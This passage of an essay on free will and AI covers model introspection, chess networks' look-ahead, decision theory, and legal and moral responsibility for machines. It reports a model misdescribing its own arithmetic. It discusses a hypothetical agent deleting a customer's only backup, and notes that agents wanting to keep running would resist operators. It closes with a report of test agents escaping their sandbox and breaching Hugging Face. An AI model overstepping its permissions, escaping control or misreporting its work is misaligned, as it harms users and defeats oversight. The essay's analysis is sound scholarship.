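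The result closely resembles Wegner and Wheatley's. In both experiments, the subject had a thought that matched what happened next, then claimed an act that somebody else had performed. Both the model's check and the human feeling can be wrong when someone plants the right thought at the right time. The model's check was also unreliable. When the researchers asked models in related tests whether they noticed an injected thought, even the best models did so in only a minority of trials.

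The experiment is evidence about information inside a model and the reports that depend on it, but it does not show that the model felt anything when it disowned the word. A program could pass a simple version of this test by logging its planned outputs and comparing each word with the log, and hardly anyone would conclude that the program had feelings.

### Reading a model's decision before its reasons

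Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If a researcher can read the answer from the model's internal activity before the reasoning starts, the written reasons, rather like Libet's conscious urge, seem to come after the decision has been made.

Evidence suggests that models settle some things early. In 2025, Zhichen Dong and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of language models that had read a prompt but not yet begun to reply. The classifiers could predict features of the whole reply better than chance, including which multiple-choice option the model would give at the end of its answer. The same year, Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, its activity already represented a word that could end that line, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that representation,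 the model ended the line with another suitable word, and when they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

The couplet study goes further than Libet could, because engineers can alter a model's internal states and so test whether an early signal causes the later act or merely comes before it. Libet could record a rise in voltage and see what followed, but he couldn't remove the rise and see whether the hand still moved. His interpreters still disagree about whether the rise caused the movement.

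The likeness is weaker in another respect. Libet compared brain activity with the moment when a person said she became aware of her wish. A model's written reasoning doesn't report when it became aware of anything, so nothing in the experiments on models corresponds to the reported urge. Averaging can also make random noise look like a gradual rise in activity before a choice. That can't explain early activity in a model that chooses without random sampling, although a weak early signal may still show only a leaning toward one option.

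Early decoding with a classifier shows that the model has its answer in a simple, readable form before it writes any reasons. The model may therefore have compared the options while reading the prompt. In that case it could still have chosen in McCarthy's sense, but the choice would not have taken place in the reasoning it wrote afterwards. Early decoding is not further evidence that the answer was determined, since fixing the seed and the computation already guarantees that.

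A model's account of its own working can be wrong. When Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. In fact, one pathway inside the model had estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit.

Whether the written reasoning affects the choice has to be tested case by case. Suppose a classifier predicts that the backup agent will choose "delete" before the agent has written a word. The company could insert a sentence into the agent's reasoning saying that the backup is the only copy of a customer's records, then let it continue. If the agent now waits, the classifier had detected a leaning that the reasoning could overturn. If the agent deletes the backup anyway and writes a fluent justification, it resembles the people who explained why they preferred a face they had rejected.

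## Whether intelligence needs a sense of open options

McCarthy thought useful robots would need some free will, which engineers would have to design into them. His claim could mean that an intelligent agent has to represent alternative actions, that it has to know it has alternatives, or that it has to feel free. An agent could represent alternatives without knowing that it does, and could know that it has them without feeling anything, so evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

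### Outgrowing fixed rules

A situation-action rule maps the features of a situation directly to an act, such as "if the disk is full, delete the oldest backup". McCarthy claimed that effective AI systems must identify their choices and reason about them to go beyond what such rules can do. For example, if 20 yes-or-no conditions could affect what the backup agent should do, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, which is too many for anyone to write a good rule for each. An agent that can predict the results of its actions doesn't need a separate rule for every combination.

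He applied this reasoning to chess, which has far too many positions to list in a table, and conjectured that playing it well requires simple deterministic free will (SDFW). He also thought in 2000 that a program as good as IBM's Deep Blue, but using a millionth of the computation, would very likely need "more free will", meaning a more elaborate way of handling its choices.

The argument assumes that a program must either store its answers or look ahead. A neural network might do neither, because it can generalise from the positions it was trained on to new ones.

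### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how far a network could get this way. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a very strong chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to reproduce these 15.3 billion estimates. To choose a move, their program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, without working through the opponent's replies.

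The program reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memorisation can't explain this, since almost every game soon reaches a position that wasn't in the training data. But its rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games sooner than programs do, that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be comparable.

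The program also had some help from search. It had no memory of its own plans and rated a checkmate in three moves no higher than a checkmate in five, so it sometimes moved aimlessly in a winning position and failed to win. To prevent this, when its five best moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99%, it checked them with Stockfish and played the one Stockfish ranked highest.

These results refute the idea that a program needs explicit search to play chess very well against people. Whether they refute McCarthy's conjecture depends on what counts as comparing consequences. Ruoss and colleagues also built smaller networks of three kinds, which fall on different sides of his line:

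| What the network predicts | How the program picks a move | In McCarthy's terms | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance of winning after a given move | It scores every legal move and takes the best | A preference between actions | 83.3% |
| The chance of winning from a given position | It works out the position after each legal move and takes the one that is worst for the opponent | A comparison of results, so SDFW | 77.5% |
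| The move Stockfish would play | It takes the most probable move | A situation-action rule, unless the network compares moves internally | 65.7% |

Much of the difference in the scores seems to come from the amount of training data, so the table doesn't show that comparing options makes a better player. As with Thompson's endgame tables, another program had also done a lot of comparing earlier, since Stockfish searched ahead to produce the training data.

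Explicit search still helps. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, the network that proposes moves for the engine Leela Chess Zero was rated 2292 without search and 2858 with a 400-simulation search. In a more recent comparison in *CHSM8* (2026), the model ChessLFM gained about 310 points from its own search but took about 30 times as long per move. Two models that used no search still scored 57.5% and 59.7% against it. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both of which search. Those ratings use a different scale from the Lichess ones, so we can't subtract one from the other.

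### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that outputs a move directly might still look ahead to future moves while computing it. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in Leela's move-choosing network, with the engine's usual search turned off. In one of their puzzles, White can win only by giving up a knight on the square g6. A black pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activity for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move, even though no piece goes to h4 until later.

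The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square, so the researchers could replace the numbers for one square with those from a slightly altered position. In the tenth layer, doing this for the square of the move the player would make one turn later, such as h4, was enough on average to reduce a 50% probability of the right first move to 13%. The largest effect from an unrelated square would have reduced it only to about 37%. The researchers could also read the later move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy.

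Jenner and colleagues used puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, so the results don't show that it looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, whereas McCarthy's criterion requires comparing lines.

Later work comes closer to showing a sense of open options. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found traces of moves up to seven turns ahead, counting both players' turns. In 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play, disrupting the squares that mattered to one line often made the network choose the other.

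*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) identified the internal features that most affected each of the two moves a newer Leela network rated most probable. The two moves shared only about 7% of these features, and under 2% when the network rated one move much more probable than the other. In one position, White could give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, and the network gave this move a probability of 28.8%. When the researchers made the network represent h7 as defended by a black rook, the probability fell to 9.3%, as it should, since defending the pawn would prevent the checkmate. However, the network's output stage computes a score for each move from its starting and finishing squares, so some of the separation between moves comes from this design.

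Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that a network can represent a good option and then not take it. In 8,648 puzzles, one of the middle layers of the chess network Leela ranked the correct move first, but the final layer ranked another move higher. The look-ahead seemed to work normally, and 97% of the time the network's estimate of the winning chances was higher for the position after the correct move. The later layers tended to prefer safer moves. When the researchers weakened the preference for reducing the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

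This is a problem for ascribing SDFW to the network, because SDFW requires an agent to compare the results and then do what it prefers. The network outputs its estimate of winning chances separately from its choice of move, and the estimate doesn't control the choice unless the engine also searches. So the network contains much of what McCarthy's first stage requires, but doesn't reliably carry out the second.

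The couplet experiment provides similar evidence outside chess. When "rabbit" was suppressed, Claude 3.5 Haiku used "habit" instead, a word that its activity had also represented before it began the line. The model therefore had at least two candidate endings available, although the experiment doesn't show that it worked out the consequences of each.

McCarthy was wrong if he meant that a strong chess program must contain a search that somebody wrote. His broader claim has more support, because a network developed some look-ahead in training without being programmed to, and its success on hard puzzles depends on that look-ahead. But these experiments examined particular networks, so they don't show that every capable system has to work this way.

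A better test would use unfamiliar situations, where learned habits should be less useful. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports that a chess model lost 63% of its games of Chess960, a variant in which the pieces start on shuffled squares, and 35% of its very fast games of ordinary chess. But its opponents' average rating was 2041 in the Chess960 games and only 1572 in the ordinary ones, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the unfamiliar positions.

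### Knowing how much is open

An agent can have an option without knowing it. McCarthy's 2000 paper also describes someone who knows he has an option before he knows how to use it. He reads in a newspaper chess column that White can checkmate in three moves, so he knows he could do it from that position, but he hasn't yet worked out the moves.

An agent can also compare how much different situations leave open. In symbols, McCarthy's later ranking of situations by freedom counts s₁ as at least as free as s₂ if, for every condition f,

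(some single action achieves f from s₂) → (some single action achieves f from s₁).

Suppose the backup agent looks after three servers. On server C it can only delete the oldest backup or wait. Servers A and B allow both of these, but on A the agent can also copy that backup to a second disk, and on B it can also compress that backup. A is freer than C because the agent can achieve everything on A that it can on C, and more. B is freer than C for the same reason. But neither A nor B is at least as free as the other, since each allows a result that the other doesn't.

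In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure that gives every situation a number. They called it empowerment, and it says how much an agent's actions can affect what the agent will later observe. For one step ahead, it is

E(s) = max I(A; S′).

Here A is the action, S′ is the state the agent observes afterwards, and I is the number of bits of information S′ gives about A. The maximum is taken over all possible assignments of probabilities to the actions. If each action always leads to a different state, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. The agent's empowerment is therefore 1 bit on server C and about 1.58 bits on servers A and B. If copying on server A failed half the time, and a failed copy had the same result as waiting, the agent's empowerment there would be only about 1.17 bits.

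Neither measure depends on whether the options are worth having. If the agent could also give a file any of ten useless names on server C, its empowerment there would be about 3.58 bits, more than twice the figure for A. Having fewer options is sometimes better. McCarthy mentioned burning one's bridges and promising to love until death. He suggested that people may do such things because they don't trust their future preferences, or because a commitment benefits them now, but he found the conditions too difficult to formalise.

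An agent doesn't always need to know about its options to benefit from them. A chess program that searches deeply enough will avoid many cramped positions because they lead to losses. Engineers could also calculate the empowerment of a very simple robot that has no information about its own options.

Knowing one's options is more useful when one's future goals are uncertain. A student may reason that mathematics will give her a wider choice of careers, although she doesn't yet know which she will want. McCarthy also wanted robots to be able to ask, "Did I make the wrong decision just now? Can I reverse it?" A robot can't answer these questions without some record of what else it could have done. So an agent that learns and plans over years has a strong practical reason to know its options, but an agent can be excellent at a narrow task without this knowledge.

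### Why a decision is hard to know in advance

An agent that reasons about its options may also try to predict which one it will take. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, argues that no agent has a reliable general method for predicting its own choices, even if everything it does is determined. He bases this on Turing's proof that no general method can determine whether any given program will eventually stop.

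Suppose a program called Oracle could read any decision-maker's code and any yes-or-no question, and always predict correctly whether the decision-maker would answer "yes", answer "no" or never answer. Someone could then write a program called Contrary that runs Oracle to predict Contrary's own answer. Contrary answers "no" if Oracle predicts "yes", and answers "yes" if Oracle predicts "no" or predicts that Contrary will never answer. Oracle is wrong in every case, so it can't exist.

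Real decisions have deadlines, which makes them easier to predict in principle. If silence after T steps counts as a "no", anyone can find the answer by running the decision-maker for T steps. But Lloyd shows that any method that works for every decision-maker must sometimes take more than T steps. Otherwise, someone could use it to build a version of Contrary that answers before the deadline.

Lloyd's proof concerns only methods that have to work for every decision-maker, so it does not support his broader conclusion that nobody can take a short cut through a decision. Many individual decisions are easy to predict. List's friends know that he will order a soft drink, and an engineer who can see the backup agent's two scores knows that it will delete the backup. Lloyd also counts steps rather than seconds, so a copy of the decision-maker on a faster computer could finish first. He imagines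 a computer that simulates someone's brain and announces her decision before she reaches it, which he thinks she would find demoralising.

Lloyd explains why an agent can't always know its decisions in advance, but not why it usually doesn't know the one it is about to make. McCarthy's simpler point, that the agent hasn't finished computing its decision, explains the usual case better.

### The five-and-ten problem

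Some agents could work out what they will do before they have properly compared their options. *Embedded Agency* (2019) shows how this can go wrong with an agent that can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. The agent knows its own code, which tells it to look for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y." If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

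It seems obvious that the agent will take the $10. But in the logic it uses, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. So if the agent doesn't take the $10, "if I take the $10, I get $0" is automatically true. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0." The trouble then arises as follows:

1. Suppose P has a proof and the agent finds it.
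2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent's code makes it take the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can prove this much by studying its own code.
6. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if P has a proof, P is true" can also prove P.
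7. So, given enough time, the agent proves P and takes the $5.

Every step is valid, and P is true because the agent makes it true by acting on it. The agent's mistake is to use P to predict what would happen if it took the $10. P is useless for this, since its second half is true only because the agent leaves the $10 behind.

Having the agent trust the easiest proofs may not avoid the problem. In this example, it is very easy to prove that taking the $10 leads to $10, but *Embedded Agency* points out that misleading proofs can be short too, and that they don't get much longer when the world is harder to predict. In a complicated world, the agent might therefore find the misleading proof first. Uncertainty doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this choice can make the same mistake about the cases that make up the 95%.

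*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a more effective remedy, which is to make the agent willing to defy any proof about what it will do. The agent first looks for a proof that it won't take the $10, and if it finds one, it takes the $10. The proof's conclusion would then be false, so the agent can't find such a proof if its system of logic is sound. If this search is long enough, it also rules out an early proof of P, because a proof that makes the agent take the $5 would also give it a proof that it won't take the $10.

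This rule works in the simple example, but it makes the agent's safety depend on sound logic. If faulty reasoning let the backup agent "prove" that it would never erase every disk, the rule would make it erase them all.

Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that many standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents use them to reason about themselves, and it proposes two logics that avoid Löb's theorem. An agent using either one couldn't reach P by the route above, but it would still need a way to work out what would happen if it did something it won't do.

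McCarthy's cut wire provides one remedy. If the agent ignores how its code produces its output and works out what would follow from each possible output, it finds that taking the $10 leads to $10. This method gives the right answer here, but it ran into difficulty when the same program ran on two servers. None of the remedies is yet a complete theory of how an agent should reason about its own decisions.

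Few software agents prove theorems about their own code, but an agent that learns from its own records can make a similar mistake. Suppose the backup agent has waited only on nights when the network had already failed. Its records link waiting with outages, so it predicts that waiting is bad and deletes the backup instead. It then never collects the evidence that would correct the prediction.

An agent that reasons about itself has to keep its options open in its calculations until it has compared them, even if it could predict which one it will take. It does not need to know that it has options to do this, because a programmer could build the procedure into its method of calculation without giving it any way to represent that it has a choice.

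### Whether the agent has to feel free

To show that intelligence requires a feeling of freedom, researchers would have to find agents that represent and compare their options equally well but differ in whether they feel free. If the agents without the feeling were consistently worse at solving problems, that would be evidence that the feeling itself contributes to problem solving. They would also need to detect the feeling independently of how well the agent performs.

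Testing whether intelligence needs a sense of open options would be difficult but possible with people. Some people with depersonalisation, a condition in which one feels detached from oneself, say they feel like robots or spectators of their own actions. Researchers could test how well they plan, revise a plan and find new options. If they did as well as other people, that would suggest that intelligence doesn't need a sense of open options. If they did worse, the researchers would have to rule out distress and poor concentration as the cause. The researchers would also have to check whether the sense of open options was absent or only changed.

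The chess experiments can't settle whether intelligence requires a feeling of freedom, because the researchers altered information about moves and didn't measure any feeling. If the networks feel nothing, their play shows that strong chess doesn't require a feeling of freedom. Someone who thinks intelligence requires it could reply that chess is too narrow a skill to count. Experiments like the one with the planted word "bread" test whether a model can access its own internal states, which is closer to knowing one's options than to feeling free.

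Lloyd's argument and Löb's theorem also can't show that a program has to feel something to decide well, because they apply whether or not the program feels anything. Lloyd proposes a test for free will. Its first questions, quoted in the forum post *[LINK] A Turing test for free will*, are whether one is a decider, whether one uses recursive reasoning to make decisions, and whether one can at least partly simulate one's own behaviour. Lloyd claims that an agent that passes will tend to believe it has free will. Even if he is right, an agent might hold that belief without any accompanying feeling.

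McCarthy thought that consciousness of its choices helps an agent because the agent can use what it knows about them. The feeling of having open options might be a side effect of this knowledge, in which case evolution could have given us the feeling without its being useful. Or the feeling might be the form in which the human brain makes the knowledge available. In that case, a person who lost the feeling would plan less well, but a machine that stored the same knowledge differently would not need the feeling.

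## What accountability requires of the one who chose

An agent can make good or bad decisions without feeling free. Suppose the deleted backup did hold the only copy of a customer's records. When the customer asks who is responsible, she could mean any of four things.

| Kind of responsibility | What it means | Does it require free will? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | One's conduct helped to bring the result about | No. A flood could be causally responsible for the same loss |
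| Answerability | Others can properly ask one to give reasons for what happened | For one's own acts, only the ability to choose for reasons, which a determined agent may have. For the acts of others, a position of authority can be enough |
| Basic desert | One deserves blame or praise just for what one did | Yes, in the sense that compatibilists and incompatibilists dispute |
| Legal liability | A court can make one pay, stop or go to prison | It depends on the rule. Serious crimes usually require ordinary powers of understanding and control, while some rules require no choice at all |

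The backup agent is causally responsible for the loss, and so is the company that let it run overnight. Answerability is less clear. We can ask the agent why it deleted the backup, but its reply helps only if it gives the reasons that produced the deletion. The company's director can answer for the deletion even though she was asleep at the time, because she can explain why nobody had to approve it.

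A hard determinist can accept that the agent caused the loss, that the director should explain it and that the company should pay. She denies only that anyone deserves to suffer for it.

### What courts test

In 1843 Daniel M'Naghten shot and killed Edward Drummond, the private secretary of the British prime minister. A jury acquitted him because he was insane, and after a public outcry the House of Lords asked the judges to state the law. They answered that a defendant has a defence if a disease of the mind left him unable to know what he was doing or that it was wrong. Courts in England and in many American states still use versions of the M'Naghten rule. It concerns what the defendant could understand, and a court can apply it without deciding whether determinism is true.

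Sleepwalkers raise a different problem, because they don't seem to be acting at all. In 1987 Kenneth Parks, a Canadian, drove about 23 kilometres to the home of his wife's parents, killed her mother and badly injured her father. Sleep experts testified that he had been asleep throughout. The jury acquitted him, and Canada's Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1992. Parks's brain had controlled his movements well enough to steer a car, but the court accepted that he had not acted voluntarily. English judges have instead treated violent sleepwalking as a form of insanity, which allows them to send the defendant to hospital. Both approaches depend on the defendant's condition at the time.

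The M'Naghten rule doesn't excuse someone who knows an act is wrong but can't stop himself. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962 added a test for such people, which excuses a defendant whose mental disease leaves him without "substantial capacity" to obey the law. Congress removed that test from federal law after a jury acquitted John Hinckley in 1982 of shooting President Reagan. One problem with the test was that psychiatrists couldn't reliably tell an impulse nobody could have resisted from one the defendant didn't resist. The man with the spider phobia raised the same problem, since whether he "could" pick up the spider depended on where we made the cut.

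List thinks his three conditions match the distinctions that judges draw, including the one between sober and intoxicated people. Intoxication fits less well than he suggests. In 1976 the House of Lords ruled in Robert Majewski's case that a man who gets drunk or takes drugs by choice can't use his intoxication as a defence to a charge of assault. The judges traced his responsibility back to when he was sober and could have stopped. So someone can be liable for an act he didn't control if he is to blame for losing control.

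Strict liability removes even this requirement. In *Callow v Tillstone* (1900), an English butcher was guilty of putting unfit meat on sale even though a vet had certified that it was sound. Someone who keeps a tiger has to pay for the injuries it causes, however good the cage was. The butcher and the keeper both chose to do something risky, but nobody has to show that they chose badly. Such rules make the person who profits from a risk bear its cost, and they encourage extra care, so even a free-will sceptic can support them.

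### Whether neuroscience should change the law

Stephen Morse, a professor of law at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks neuroscience changes little of this. Courts want to know whether the defendant could grasp reasons and act on them, and a brain scan matters only if it bears on that. Morse calls it the "fundamental psycholegal error" to believe that a cause of behaviour is in itself an excuse. All behaviour has causes, so if having a cause were an excuse, everybody would be excused, and courts could not distinguish a small child from a contract killer.

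Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen replied in "For the Law, Neuroscience Changes Nothing and Everything" (2004). They agree with Morse about the wording of the law, but they think people support harsh punishment because they assume that a rational criminal has libertarian free will. In their main example, scientists choose every gene of a man called Mr Puppet and script every important event of his life so that he will commit a murder. He is as rational as most murderers, so a court would convict him, yet many of us see him as partly a victim. Greene and Cohen then ask how he differs from a murderer whose genes and upbringing nobody planned.

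This is nearly Pereboom's argument about Plum, and compatibilists can answer it in the same ways. Greene and Cohen also predict that as neuroscience makes the causes of decisions easier to see, people will lose interest in retribution and accept punishment only for its good effects, such as deterrence.

Even if Greene and Cohen are right, most of the legal tests would survive. A threat of prison deters only people who can understand it and control themselves, so a court that cared only about the effects of punishment would still have to ask about those abilities. Morse is right that determinism doesn't make these tests pointless. But passing them doesn't show that a defendant deserves to suffer, and Greene and Cohen deny that he does. Their argument doesn't depend much on brain scans, since a determinist could have made it in 1843.

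The backup agent is already as transparent as Greene and Cohen expect people to become. Engineers can follow every step from the full disk to the deletion, and after that they would want to fix the agent and would hardly want it to suffer. This fits the prediction but is weak evidence for it, because few people would want a program to suffer even if they couldn't follow its steps.

### Blame as an attitude and blame as a tool

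In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson tried to settle the dispute by looking at what blame is. If a man treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he does it out of contempt, but I will resent only the contempt. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness are responses to the good or ill will that people show us. We withhold resentment when we learn that there was no ill will, because the man didn't see the hand, or that he is very young or seriously deranged. In the second case we take what Strawson calls the objective attitude and see him as someone "to be managed or handled or cured or trained".

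Determinism provides neither kind of reason, since it doesn't imply that everyone who treads on a hand does so by accident or that everyone is deranged. Strawson also doubted that we could give up resentment because of a theory, since ordinary human relationships consist largely of such attitudes. His son Galen objects that these attitudes seem to assume that people truly deserve blame. If so, our inability to give them up doesn't make them fair. This is a good reply to anyone who tries to infer from our feelings that people deserve blame, but it does less damage to the more modest claim that we are right to hold one another to a standard of goodwill.

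Other philosophers justify blame by its effects. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that the person responsible for a crime is the one whose motives we have to influence to prevent another. This explains why we excuse a sleepwalker, whom threats can't deter. It explains less well why we shouldn't punish an innocent man to deter criminals, or why we can train a dog with rewards and penalties without thinking it guilty of anything. Manuel Vargas avoids some of these problems by judging the whole practice of blame by its effects. On his view, we are justified in blaming wrongdoers, and only wrongdoers, if that practice makes people better at recognising moral reasons and acting on them.

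Both approaches have odd results for a system that engineers can retrain, copy or switch off. Developers take the objective attitude to their models every day because their job is to train them. That shows little about the models, since a teacher can train a pupil and still resent his insults. On Strawson's view, to be accountable the system would have to be able to show good or ill will and take part in relationships in which people demand and accept apologies. The backup agent doesn't meet these conditions. A long-running assistant that remembered breaking a promise and tried to make up for it would come closer, but if it felt no guilt, it could not give a resentful user everything she wanted.

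If we judge blame by its effects, it is usually a poor way to change a machine. A customer's scolding may have no effect on the agent once the session ends. Engineers can alter the weights directly, so it makes more sense to put pressure on the people who decide whether to alter them. Correction and punishment also differ when an agent has copies. Suppose a thousand copies are running and one of them erases a customer's records. Retraining the weights they share changes all thousand, which is sensible as a correction but would be unjust as a punishment, because 999 of them did nothing wrong.

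Switching the agent off would protect other customers whether or not it deserved punishment. The shutdown would deter other agents only if they knew about it and wanted to keep running. Engineers could make agents punishable by giving them that desire, but the agents would then have a reason to resist their operators.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn would leave some harms with nobody to blame. His argument about the "responsibility gap" runs roughly as follows:

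1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which includes being able to predict how it will behave.
2. The makers of a learning machine don't write the rules it ends up following, so they can't predict its behaviour in new situations.
3. The people who operate it can't predict its behaviour either.
4. The machine isn't a suitable bearer of responsibility.
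5. So for some of the harm it does, nobody is responsible.

Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept that the usual ways of assigning responsibility don't cover them.

One reply is that control doesn't require prediction. List quotes Sven Nyholm, who sees today's machines as partners in collaborations where people "initiate, supervise, and manage" what the machine does. A manager can't predict everything her staff will do, but she still controls them in Dennett's sense. A company that knows it can't predict what its agent will do, but still lets it delete files unsupervised, is in much the same position as Majewski, who could not foresee his assaults but could foresee what drink and drugs might do to him. Maximilian Kiener suggests that people can also take responsibility voluntarily, by agreeing to answer for a machine even if they are not at fault.

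These replies largely close the gap for answerability and legal liability, but not for desert. If the developers were careful and the harm was a real surprise, perhaps nobody deserves blame, just as nobody deserves blame for some accidents with ordinary machines. John Danaher worries that people won't accept this, because they want to see someone suffer for a serious harm. If neither the machine nor its makers deserve to suffer, people may pick a scapegoat or lose faith in the law. He calls this the retribution gap.

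Others would fill the gap by holding the machine itself accountable. *The Nonexistent Moral Agency of Robots* (Simon, 2020) describes a dispute about this between Selmer Bringsjord and John Sullins. Bringsjord's robot PERI could hold on to a ball that represented the Earth or drop it, but its programmers determined which, and Bringsjord concluded that no robot chooses for itself. Sullins replied that upbringing and culture "program" people too, so the same argument would show that we aren't moral agents. Simon defends Bringsjord, arguing that nobody chooses a child's genes, whereas programmers determine everything a robot can do. That claim about programmers is a poor description of learning agents, which sometimes do things their developers tried to prevent.

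List requires more of a responsible machine than Sullins does. List holds that moral responsibility takes both free will and the capacity for moral thought. He thinks great apes probably have free will in his sense but largely lack that capacity. So even if the backup agent did choose, that alone would not make it blameworthy. An AI system with free will could later become a candidate for blame if it could also recognise that erasing someone's records without permission is wrong and let that affect what it did.

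### The comparison with corporations

Companies are artificial agents that we already hold responsible. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that a company can be responsible in its own right if it faces morally significant choices, can judge its options on the evidence, and has enough control to act on its judgement.

When a company decides by vote, its choices can differ from its members' choices added together. Suppose three directors have to decide whether to let the backup agent run unattended. They agree that it should do so only if the company needs it to and the risk is acceptable.

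| | Is it needed? | Is the risk acceptable? | Should it run unattended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the two grounds separately and draws its conclusion from those votes, the agent runs. That is the company's decision, even though two of the three directors think the agent shouldn't run.

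In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the company's prosecution for manslaughter collapsed because English law at the time required a senior individual to be personally guilty. Parliament changed the law in 2007, and a court can now convict a company of manslaughter for the way it organised its work.

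Kendy Hess, whom List cites, argues that companies act freely because they act from their own "actional springs" and through their own reasons-responsive mechanisms. Hess is replying to critics who call companies puppets of the people who run them. List thinks companies also meet his three conditions, and that the case for free will in AI systems is similar.

The comparison with a company supports the idea that something can choose without being a single living thing, but gives much weaker support for holding machines legally responsible. A company owns money that a court can take, and the people in it can feel ashamed, resign or reorganise it. The backup agent owns nothing, so its owner would pay any fine. Giving the agent a small fund could make matters worse, because the owner could then tell the customer to sue the agent and accept whatever the fund contained.

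### Whether people blame machines

Experiments suggest that people blame machines, though usually less than they blame each other. In 2012 Peter Kahn and colleagues had 40 students play a game in which a humanoid robot called Robovie counted the objects they had found. The robot miscounted and told them they had not won the $20 prize. Afterwards, 65% held it morally accountable to some degree. On average they thought it more accountable than a vending machine but less so than a person.

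Gabriel Lima and colleagues reported in 2021 that people wanted to punish AI systems and robots that had caused harm, even though they didn't think the systems had mental states. The 3,559 participants in their two studies also doubted that punishment would deter anything or give the machine what it deserved, and they were unwilling to let machines own assets that a court could take. Their wish to punish seems to have come before any view about what punishment could achieve.

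In a 2014 study of what people think blame requires, Andrew Monroe, Kyle Dillon and Bertram Malle asked participants about ordinary humans, robots and mixtures of the two. Participants ascribed more free will and blame to agents they saw as more able to choose and act intentionally. Whether the agent had a soul made little further difference. When humans and machines share control, the humans may get more than their share of the blame. Edmond Awad and colleagues found in 2020 that if a driver and an automated car both made mistakes, people blamed the driver more.

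These studies show that Danaher's worry is realistic, because people can want to punish something even when they believe that punishing it would serve no purpose. The studies don't show who is responsible.

### Autonomy as a defence, and machines as persons

A company might try to use the machine's independence as an excuse. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about bereavement discounts, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812.

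California has since made the point part of its civil law. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. A developer can still argue that its system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that somebody else was partly at fault.

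The bill therefore leaves open whether machines choose. Even if a court accepted that the backup agent chose, in List's full sense, to delete the file, the company would still have to defend its own conduct.

Lawmakers have shown little interest in making machines legal persons. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the Commission did not propose one, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems have no legal personality. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI systems as persons. When Stephen Thaler tried to name his AI system as an inventor, an American appeals court in 2022 and the UK Supreme Court in 2023 ruled that an inventor must be human. Both courts were interpreting patent statutes, so their rulings don't establish that a machine could never bear duties.

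### Who answered for the agents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". In it, OpenAI also admits to human failures. It had run the tests without the safeguards it uses in its public products. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents reaching the internet. Its monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running on these tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

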